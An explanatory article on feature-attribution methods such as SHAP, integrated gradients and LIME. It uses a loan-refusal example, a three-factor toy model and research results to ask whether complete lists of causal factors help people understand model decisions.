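# Do Complete Lists of Causal Factors Help People Understand Model Decisions?

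## What attribution methods promise and what understanding would mean

Attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by giving each factor behind it a score. A factor is anything that can change the output, such as a fact about a loan applicant, a word in a document, a pixel in an image, or a component inside the model. Developers use the scores to find faults in their models, and companies use them to justify decisions to customers and regulators. Several of the best-known methods produce scores that together account for the whole output. Finding out whether these scores help people understand the decision better requires studying the people who read them, because the scores can be complete either way.

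Suppose a bank uses a model to decide whether to lend, and it refuses someone a loan. The model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to records of past loans. It takes in forty facts about the applicant, called input features, and returns one number, called the output, which is the estimated chance that the applicant will default. The output for this applicant is 31%, and the bank lends only when the output is below 20%. For an average applicant, it would be 12%.

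The bank could explain the refusal with a list of all forty features, each with a score in percentage points. Card balances close to their limits add 7 points, three accounts opened in the past six months add 5, a steady income subtracts 2, and the smallest scores are a few hundredths of a point. The forty scores sum to 19, the difference between 12% and 31%. Or the bank could write one sentence, "Your cards are close to their limits and you have opened several new accounts lately." The list is a full enumeration, an explanation meant to include every factor that influenced the output. The sentence is a selected explanation, which includes only a few factors, chosen to suit the person asking.

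Each score in the list is an attribution, and it has meaning only relative to a baseline, the reference input from which the method counts contributions. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution for a model F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a baseline x′ as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the output F(x). They trace the need for a baseline to the way people assign blame, which involves considering, at least implicitly, what would have happened without the cause. For image recognition, they suggest a black image as the baseline. The bank's list uses the average applicant. If the bank had compared this applicant with one whose output was exactly 20%, the scores would have had to add up to 11 points instead of 19, and the order of the rows might have changed.

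### Human-friendly explanations and complete causal attribution

Christoph Molnar distinguished the two kinds of explanation in *Human-friendly Explanations*, a section of an early edition of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (third edition 2025). He advises giving most audiences one to three reasons, even if the world is more complex. He argues that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, so a refused applicant wants to know what would have to change, not every factor for or against refusal. He calls an explanation that covers all the factors a "complete causal attribution" and says it is needed when the law requires specifying every influencing feature or when someone is debugging the model.

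Molnar bases this advice on a survey of research into how people explain events to one another. He reports no experiment in which applicants or developers worked with long and short lists. He also concedes that a short explanation omits part of the truth, as when someone attributes a stock market crash to one or two of its millions of causes.

The two exceptions also concern people other than the refused applicant. In *Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter new to the third edition, Molnar distinguishes a system's creators, the auditors who investigate it, and the "decision subjects" it affects, and he expects these groups to need very different justifications. A developer looking for a fault is a creator, while the applicant is a decision subject who may want grounds for contesting the refusal. Molnar says that researchers who propose new methods, himself included, rarely discuss which goals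 the methods serve.

### Three meanings of "complete"

An explanation can be complete in at least three ways, and it can have any one of them without the others.

An attribution may name every factor, but the length of the list depends on which kinds of factors it counts. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes scores for input features, for training examples, and for model components such as single neurons. The bank's forty rows cover all the input features but leave out past loans and the model's components. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, the input features alone would fill 10,000 rows.

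It may instead add up. Additive completeness is the property that the scores sum to the difference between the output and the baseline output:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues treat this as a sanity check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". They think it matters most when people use the model's numeric output itself, as when a model sets insurance premiums from credit data. A chart can have this property without giving every factor its own row. Molnar (2023), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*, prints an example from SHAP, a popular method that computes one score per input feature. The model estimates the probability that a person earns more than $50,000. Its average output is 0.779, and its output for this person is 0.999. The chart accounts for the whole difference in ten rows, nine for individual features and one for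 "3 other features", which it doesn't name.

Finally, an explanation may describe how the factors work together, which a list of scores generally does not. Molnar illustrates the arithmetic behind SHAP with three friends who share a $51 taxi ride home. The method averages the amount each friend adds to the fare over every order in which they could have got in. Alice's share is $5.50, Bob's is $15.50 and Charlie's is $30, which add up to the full fare. Alice and Bob live together, so without Alice the ride would still cost $51. Without Bob, who insists on a luxury car, it would cost $41, and without Charlie it would cost $25. Leaving out Alice would save nothing, leaving out Bob would save $10 and leaving out Charlie would save $26, but readers could not work out these savings from the three shares alone.

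The refused applicant is in the same position. Paying down the cards may not lower the estimate by 7 points, because the effect of high balances may depend on the new accounts. Instead of averaging, a method can identify such interactions and show their contributions explicitly, and *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* describes both options. Showing interactions can make the explanation much longer, since forty features form 780 pairs and groups of three would add more.

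Requiring the scores to add up to the change in output also doesn't determine a single correct list. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function whose output is the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of 0 for both and actual inputs of 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Their method, integrated gradients, credits the whole rise to the first input. Averaging over orders, as in the taxi example, credits half to each. Both lists sum to 1, and the researchers call a preference between them "somewhat subjective". Setting either input back to 0 would return the output to 0, but a reader couldn't learn that from either list.

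### Causes of the output and causes in the world

The word "causal" in Molnar's phrase also needs care, because an attribution concerns what moved the model's output, and a feature can do that without affecting the event the model predicts. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription product, so they knew the true effects. They trained a model to predict who would renew and ran SHAP on it. Customers who reported more bugs got higher predictions, although in the simulation reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and encountering one had a small negative effect. Customers who needed the product used it more, encountered and reported more bugs, and renewed.

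Discounts had the wrong sign because the simulated sales staff gave the largest ones to customers likely to leave. Advertising ranked among the top three features even though it had no effect. The score for the state of the economy, which was independent of the other features, was about right. None of this is a fault when forecasting revenue, but a manager who read the scores as advice would conclude that the company should ship more bugs.

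The same gap can be dangerous in medicine. *Goals of Interpretability* describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Asthma lowered the model's output but did not protect the patients. Doctors had treated them earlier and more aggressively, and the model had no data on the treatment.

Attribution methods also differ in how closely they keep to the model. To score a feature, a method has to estimate what the model would output if some features were unknown. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of filling in the unknown features. One ignores the known features, while the other uses correlations in the data to guess the unknown features from the known ones. The second approach can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. In the paper's test on US health survey data, a model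 predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but the second approach gave it some of the credit because it correlates with the inputs.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. Using data from the lending site LendingClub, they ranked each applicant's features by score and reset up to ten of them, one after another, to the average value. The model's predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the ranking that ignores correlations. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the correlation-based ranking recovered more of the 40. The loan test measured the model's estimate of risk and involved no actual applicants, so it does not show that following the list would make anyone more likely to repay. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) relies entirely on the data and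 the predictions to estimate scores, with no access to the model. This is a serious limitation for an applicant who wants to know what the bank's model did.

### Measures of understanding

Molnar's chapter *Interpretability* gives two definitions of interpretability, both from other researchers. The first is the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. The second is the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. The second definition is much easier to test.

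Forward simulation directly tests whether people can predict a model's output. In the version Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a participant receives an input and an explanation and has to predict the output, whether or not it is correct. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats success on this test as a minimal requirement. If prior knowledge of the subject doesn't help, a participant who beats chance must have learned something about the model's rule, though that may not carry over to working with the model on real decisions. Lists that add up pose a problem for this test, because a participant who has the baseline output and all forty scores for an applicant can add them to get the answer without knowing why any score is what it is.

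Counterfactual simulation is harder to pass that way, because the participant has to predict how the output changes when the input changes. For example, a participant might be asked whether the bank's model would still put this applicant above 20% if two of the new accounts were closed. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) asks for the prediction first without the explanation and then with it, so that any gain is due to the explanation. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) reverses the task by having participants alter a feature themselves to try to produce a different output.

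In both tests, people score well by agreeing with the model, even where it is wrong. Error detection measures the ability that matters for debugging, which is noticing that an output is wrong or that it rests on a bad rule, such as telling wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures of reliance, the "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their first answer for the model's, and the "weight of advice", which is how far they move towards it. Neither accounts for whether the advice is correct. Someone who always follows a model that is right 80% of the time will be right 80% of the time without needing to understand anything, so researchers often measure reliance on correct and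 incorrect advice separately. They have not agreed on a single score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds three main views in the literature. One counts every correct final decision as appropriate reliance, while another counts only cases in which the person and the model initially disagreed.

Self-rated understanding, meaning people's own reports of whether they understand, is easy to collect and easy to inflate. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found that many studies asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether a method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. They also cite evidence that experts can be vastly overconfident about explanation methods they helped to design.

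### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether the explanation improves results, for instance by helping them find more errors. They recommend a demanding baseline, which is how much human-written explanations help with the same task. Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified task, so researchers can recruit more lay participants at lower cost. Examples include forward simulation, counterfactual simulation, and asking people which of two explanations is better. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores explanations on a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features they contain. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the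 proxy.

They had no such validation for the number of factors. Their paper lists the number of "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation, among the properties that might affect how useful the explanation is, and leaves this as a hypothesis for experiments to test.

Few papers on explainable AI report testing with people. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms that suggested testing with people, and when the team read those, they found that 128 had done so, or 0.7% of the total. That is probably an undercount, because the search would have missed papers that mentioned participants only in the main text. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five evaluated with users. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some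 relied on two or three experts.

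## How gradient, perturbation and Shapley methods score the factors

Attribution methods score factors in three main ways. Gradient methods measure how steeply the output changes when a factor changes by a tiny amount. Perturbation methods switch off parts of the input and measure how the output changes. Shapley methods add the factors one at a time, in many orders, and average the change in output from adding each one. These methods can produce different lists of scores for the same decision, and only some of the lists have scores that add up to the change in output.

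A model with three factors is enough to show the differences:

f(a, b, c) = 2a + bc

The output is 3 at the input a = b = c = 1 and 0 at the baseline a = b = c = 0, so the scores in a list with additive completeness have to sum to 3. Factor a contributes on its own, while b and c contribute only through their product, so removing either one removes the whole product.

### Plain gradients and gradient times input

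The gradient is the list of the output's slopes, one for each factor. A slope of 2 means a tiny increase in the factor raises the output by twice that amount. Neural-network software computes all the slopes in one backward pass, so gradient methods are fast even for images with many thousands of pixels.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used slopes to rank the pixels of photographs. Their network computed a score S for each of 1,000 categories. Close to a particular image I₀, they approximated the score by a linear function:

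S(I) ≈ w · I + constant, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

A large weight in w marks a pixel where a small change would strongly affect the score. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and the saliency map, a heat map over the image, shows the largest of the three slopes, ignoring the sign. The map therefore doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. The researchers expected the sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although they had trained their network without information about where the objects were. The competition tested whether the maps could locate objects, not whether they accounted for the network's decisions.

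A slope is a rate of change and not yet a contribution. Gradient times input turns it into one by multiplying it by the factor's value:

score of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model, where it equals the weight times the value. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if the data encode black as 0, black pixels always score 0, so the map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

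At the input of the three-factor model, the slopes are 2 for a, 1 for b and 1 for c. Every factor equals 1, so gradient times input also gives 2, 1 and 1. These sum to 4, although the output is only 3, because the method counts the product bc twice. Setting either b or c to zero would lower the output by 1, and so would setting both to zero. Each score correctly measures the effect of changing one factor alone, which is often what a refused applicant wants to know, but the scores can't be added together. In models with curved responses, even the single-factor scores are only approximate.

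### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

Saliency maps made from plain gradients look speckled, with bright pixels scattered far from the object. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that many of the speckles were meaningless. They changed an image so slightly that a person could not see the difference. The network still classified it correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel swung sharply along the way. SmoothGrad therefore makes m copies of the image, adds random noise ε to each, and averages the maps:

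smoothed map of x = (1/m) × [map of (x + ε₁) + … + map of (x + εₘ)]

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye, on 200 images, because there was no correct map to compare them with. The smoothed maps looked more coherent, but that doesn't make them more accurate. They say the scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide factors that matter. Smoothing doesn't change the scores for the three-factor model, because the slopes still average 2, 1 and 1.

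Grad-CAM produces a much coarser map. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording where its pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps Aᵏ from the last convolutional layer and weight each one by the average slope of the category's score y across its Z cells:

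weight of map k = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Grad-CAM map = max(0, Σₖ weight of map k × Aᵏ)

In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid is 14 by 14, so 196 scores cover the whole photograph. Grad-CAM sets negative scores to zero, which removes every region that counted against the category. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only positive evidence, and found that without this step the maps sometimes highlighted other objects. A bank that explained a loan refusal this way would leave the applicant's steady income off the list. Grad-CAM therefore shortens the explanation by design, by merging pixels into large cells and dropping negative evidence.

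### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradients can miss a factor when the output has levelled off, a problem called saturation. For example, the output of the model f(x) = min(x, 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is x = 2. The slope at x = 2 is 0, so plain gradients and gradient times input both give the only factor a score of 0. SmoothGrad does too, unless its noise is large enough to push x below 1. The bank's model would behave like this if each of the first three new accounts raised the estimate and later ones made no difference. An applicant with six new accounts would then see a score of 0 for them.

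Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function, written differently, to argue for integrated gradients. Their method moves from the baseline x′ to the input x in a straight line and collects the slopes along the way:

score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the distance covered, and the integral is the average slope. For min(x, 1), the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output. Lowering x from 2 to 1.5 would have no effect, which is clear from the gradient of 0 but not from the score of 1.

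In the three-factor model, every factor equals α at each point on the line, so the slopes are 2, α and α. Their averages are 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Each factor changes by 1, so these averages are also the scores, and they sum to 3.

The scores always add up because the change in output between two points equals the sum of the effects of all the small movements between them. A program has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. With 20 steps, their formula gives b and c 0.525 each, for a total of 3.05 instead of 3. They advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is off.

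Any other path from the baseline to the input would give the same total but could split it differently. A path that raised b to 1 before moving c would give b a score of 0 and c a score of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line because b and c play identical roles and should get equal scores, and they prove that no other single path guarantees this. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that researchers have since found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness. They offer four new sets of requirements, each of which singles out the method within a certain class. These proofs don't show whether a list that meets the requirements is useful to a reader.

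Sundararajan and colleagues found their own scores useful for debugging a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target. Several atoms got identical scores even though they had different neighbours. When the researchers investigated, they found that the network's design did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. Molnar recommends complete lists for this kind of debugging, though in this case the people reading the scores had invented the method.

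### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) requires running the model many times but doesn't need its gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* and designed it to limit the length of its explanations. They argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, it is unreasonable to expect anyone to understand why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight.

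LIME first divides the input into parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a document or patches of an image. It makes thousands of altered copies by deleting words or greying out patches at random, and runs the model F on each copy z. Then it fits a linear model g, which predicts the outputs from which parts are present:

minimise Σ π(z) × (F(z) − g(z))², with at most K nonzero weights in g

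π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The function π gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. D is the distance between a copy and the original, and σ sets how fast the weight falls as D grows. LIME chooses the K parts with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. It then refits the weights of the remaining parts, and these K weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 for an image. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction from a model with 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes.

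For the three-factor model, suppose that LIME tries all eight combinations of factors switched on or off, and halves a combination's weight for each factor that is off. With no limit on the number of factors in the explanation, the scores are 2 for a and 0.67 each for b and c, which sum to 3.33. Adding the fitted model's constant of −0.44 brings the total to 2.89, which still doesn't match the output of 3. With a limit of one factor (K = 1), the explanation gives a a score of 2 and leaves out b and c, which together supplied a third of the output.

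Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, criticise LIME for this kind of mismatch. They say its weights and penalties are chosen heuristically, meaning that the choices seemed sensible but did not follow from any stated requirement.

The short list can still expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier's prediction for one post relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A few rows were enough to reveal the problem because these words had large weights. If a model relied on hundreds of irrelevant features with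 small weights, the limit K would exclude most of them.

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases where no short list of factors would be faithful. If the model is far from linear even near the input, a linear approximation will fit badly, so they suggest showing users an estimate of the fit. The method also cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", because no patch of the photograph is responsible for the label.

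### Shapley values and SHAP

The averaging in Molnar's taxi example is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a group effort. For n factors, the formula is

score of i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of factors that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the factors in S are known. The second bracket is the change in that output when i is added to S. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the factors in which exactly the members of S come before i.

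The three factors in the three-factor model can be added in six orders. Factor a adds 2 in all six. Factor b adds 1 in the three orders where c comes before it and nothing in the other three, so its average is 0.5. Factor c also averages 0.5. These scores match those from integrated gradients, and a model that computed 2a + 0.5b + 0.5c would have the same scores.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values often disagree on other models. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares them on (x₁ + x₂)³, with inputs of 5 and 1 and a baseline of 0. The output is 216, and both methods give complete lists that add up to it. Integrated gradients attribute 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, in proportion to the inputs, while Shapley values attribute 170 and 46.

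SHAP applies the Shapley formula to models. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over the data, given the known features, so the baseline output is the model's overall average. They name three properties that a list should have. Local accuracy is another name for additive completeness. Missingness means that an absent factor scores 0. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a factor adds at least as much as before in every combination, that factor's score must not fall. They state that only Shapley values have all three properties. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the proof also requires symmetry. For the product x₁x₂x₃, a rule that always adds the factors in the same order has all three properties, yet it gives all the credit to the last factor.

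Lundberg and Lee also asked online workers to divide credit. In one story, three men earned $5 between them because the best of them answered five questions correctly. The second man answered four correctly and the third none. Shapley values give them $3, $2 and nothing. The workers' answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with the other methods tested. However, the workers already knew the rule that produced the $5, so the experiment did not test whether scores can teach people a rule they don't know.

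The table compares the lists for f = 2a + bc.

| Method | a, b, c | Sum | Basis | Adds up by design | Shortens the list by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2, 1, 1 | 4 | Exact slope, but a heuristic measure of contribution | No | No |
| Gradient times input | 2, 1, 1 | 4 | Heuristic | No, though it does for linear models | No |
| SmoothGrad | 2, 1, 1 | 4 | Heuristic | No | No |
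| Grad-CAM | Needs a convolutional network | n/a | Heuristic | No | Yes, with large cells and no negative evidence |
| LIME, no limit | 2, 0.67, 0.67 | 3.33 | Heuristic | No | No |
| LIME, K = 1 | 2 for a only | 2 | Heuristic | No | Yes, to K factors |
| Integrated gradients | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | Stated requirements | Yes | No |
| Shapley values | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | Stated requirements | Yes | No |

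### The cost of exact Shapley values

An exact calculation has to evaluate v for every set of factors, and n factors form 2ⁿ sets. The bank's 40 features form about 1.1 trillion sets. For the 10,000 pixels of a small image, the number of sets has more than 3,000 digits. For each set, the program must average the model's output over possible values of the missing features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 features.

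Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues prove in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) that when the features are independent, computing SHAP scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. Both are easy for linear regression and decision trees, but #P-hard for logistic regression, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, a task with no known fast method. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) confirms that the difficulty depends on the version of SHAP, the type of model and the distribution of the data.

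The result for logistic regression is surprising, because it is one of the simplest models in statistics. It computes a weighted sum of the features and converts the sum into a probability, and the conversion causes the difficulty. For the weighted sum alone, Lundberg and Lee give a formula that takes one line:

score of xⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

If the bank used logistic regression, it could compute these scores exactly and almost instantly. But the scores would add up to a difference between weighted sums, not to the 19 percentage points that the applicant might understand.

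For other models, programs estimate the scores. One approach samples some of the orders at random and averages over those. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many orders. Kernel SHAP instead fits a linear model, as LIME does, but weights each combination of factors by

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where k is the number of factors present and C(n, k) is the number of combinations of that size. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights, and with every combination included, the fitted scores are exactly the Shapley values. In practice the program samples a small share of the combinations.

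Kernel SHAP gives infinite weight to the combinations with no factors and with all factors, which forces the scores to add up to the change in output however few combinations the program has sampled. With integrated gradients, a developer can tell from a wrong total that the approximation is too rough, but Kernel SHAP's total is right even when the individual scores are wrong. The bank could confirm that its forty scores sum to 19 and still not know whether the 7 points for card balances should have been 5.

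TreeSHAP is a much faster version for models made of decision trees. Its running time grows with the number of trees times the leaves per tree times the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that is 400,000, compared with a trillion sets. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can compute exact SHAP scores over the actual records in a dataset, assuming that #P-hard problems have no fast solution, although developers often call TreeSHAP's results exact. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, Lundberg said in an email that the algorithm assumes the features follow a distribution generated by the tree itself. TreeSHAP can instead use a set of reference records, which gives different scores when features are correlated.

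Deep SHAP, for neural networks, computes scores for small pieces of the network and passes them back layer by layer. Its rules come from DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. Sundararajan and Najmi show how this can go wrong with the product x₁x₂x₃, where every input is 1 and the baseline is 0. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The Shapley values for the whole function are 1/3 each. All three lists add up to 1, and the first two differ only because of the order of multiplication, which has no effect on any output.

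### How the baseline changes the scores

The choice of baseline affects every method whose scores add up to the total. If the baseline for the three-factor model has b = 1 instead of b = 0, the baseline output is still 0, so the total is still 3, but the scores become 2, 0 and 1. Factor b gets nothing because it doesn't differ from the baseline, and c gets credit for the whole product. If the baseline has a = 2, the score for a becomes −2, so a now counts against a high output instead of in favour of it. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar example and conclude that both lists are valid, but for different comparisons. They also cite Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, who found that integrated gradients with a zero baseline and with an average baseline could disagree on the sign of most features' scores.

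For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. Random noise qualifies, as does a black image, which they note may give cleaner edges. But a black image brings back the problem of the black ball, because any pixel that does not differ from the baseline scores 0.

Tables of facts about people have no baseline equivalent to a black image. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that a baseline of all zeros can give strange results, since the meaning of zero may depend on how someone encoded a feature such as gender. An average baseline avoids this, but it gives height and weight a score of 0 for anyone who is average in both, even if the model relies heavily on them.

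Sundararajan and Najmi use this behaviour to help a refused applicant. They suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age, so that the scores go only to things the applicant can change. Matching on 30 of the bank's 40 features would select the other ten for the list without giving up additive completeness, but the scores would account for a different comparison than the one with the average applicant. They acknowledge that someone has to choose the baseline and that readers have to keep it in mind when they interpret the scores.

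SHAP usually replaces the single baseline with many possible values for the missing features. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to choose these values. One ignores the known features, another bases the values on them, and the third follows the causal structure of the data. Chen and colleagues compared the first two. When Sundararajan and Najmi applied the second to data on 442 diabetes patients, seven of the ten measurements got nonzero scores even though the linear model ignored them.

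Another problem arises when a person's values are all unique in the data. If only one applicant in the records has an income of $43,217, knowing the income is enough to identify the applicant and therefore the output. Whichever feature is added first then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, however the model uses it. Grouping similar values reduces the problem, but there is no obvious rule for how similar they should be.

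### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* calls SHAP a prominent method, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says the version that conditions on known features has become standard in this line of research. Sarpong and Commey describe Kernel SHAP as the default for arbitrary models and note that it normally ignores correlations between features. Two explanations labelled "SHAP" may therefore use different definitions of a missing feature. Sarpong and Commey also call integrated gradients the most widely used of the methods that follow a path from a baseline.

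For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, researchers name two other methods as standard. One multiplies together the network's attention weights, which govern how much each word draws on the others, and the other passes the output score backwards through the layers. Researchers also apply gradient methods to a network's internal components. All of these claims are researchers' impressions of their own field, and the papers include no count of how many companies or developers use each method.

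## What mathematical results say a complete list can reveal

Two models can have the same list of scores and still respond differently to the same change. When every factor is 1, the models f = 2a + bc and g = 2a + 0.5b + 0.5c have the same output, 3, and the same Shapley values, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. But setting c to 0 lowers f to 2 and g to 2.5, and doubling both b and c raises f to 6 and g to 4. A reader who has only the list can't tell which of these results to expect, even though the list names every factor and its scores add up exactly to the output.

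The list has too few numbers to determine the model's average output for every set of known features. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that SHAP scores for n features give n equations. There are 2ⁿ − 1 unknowns, one for the average output under each set of known features except the full set. The three-factor model has three equations and seven unknowns, and the bank's model has forty equations and about 1.1 trillion unknowns.

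According to Sarpong and Commey, the version of SHAP that ignores correlations measures how the prediction would change if a feature took its baseline value. This is true for g, where resetting c lowers the output by c's score, but not for f, where it lowers the output by 1, twice c's score.

### Adding scores for interactions

One repair is to give interactions their own rows. The interaction score of b and c is the effect of adding both, minus the effects of adding each alone:

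v(b and c) − v(b) − v(c) + v(nothing)

Here v is the output when only the listed factors are switched on. The pair's value is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for f and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for g. The extended list for f is 2 for a, 0 for b, 0 for c and 1 for the pair, while the list for g is 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Both lists still add up to 3, but a reader can now find the effect of removing c by crossing out every row that contains it. The original lists looked the same because Shapley values split the pair's 1 equally between b and c.

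Factors can also interact in threes, fours and larger groups. Only a list with a row for every set of factors is certain to give the right answer for every combination, and such a list grows very quickly as factors are added.

| Factors (n) | Pairs, n(n − 1)/2 | All sets, 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | a number with more than 3,000 digits |

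Many of these rows may be zero. The full list for f has only two nonzero rows, one for a and one for the pair, so it is shorter than the list of three Shapley values, and it gives the reader more information. The length depends on how many interactions the model has, which a developer can limit in advance. A neural additive model computes a separate function of each feature and adds the results, so it has no interactions. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, note that leaving out interactions can make the model less accurate, and they study versions that include terms for groups of features.

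Interaction scores compare a factor's actual value with its baseline value and don't measure the effect of values in between. The refused applicant may be able to lower card balances from 95% of the limit to 80%, but the baseline is 30%, so no row in the list shows the effect of that change, even for a model without interactions.

### The impossibility theorems

The problem arises even with a single factor x. Let one model compute 0.5x and another compute the smaller of x and 1.5 − x. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 1, so any list whose scores add up to the change in output gives x a score of 0.5 in each model. Yet raising x slightly above 1 increases the first output and decreases the second.

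Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, under mild conditions, this can happen for any input and any feature. Their theorem covers every method that is both additively complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

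The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the small interval the reader is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside the interval and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this last condition.

Suppose a reader uses the scores to decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Specificity is the reader's chance of being right about the least favourable rising model, and sensitivity is the same for the least favourable falling model. The theorem states:

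specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the scores offer no guarantee better than guessing.

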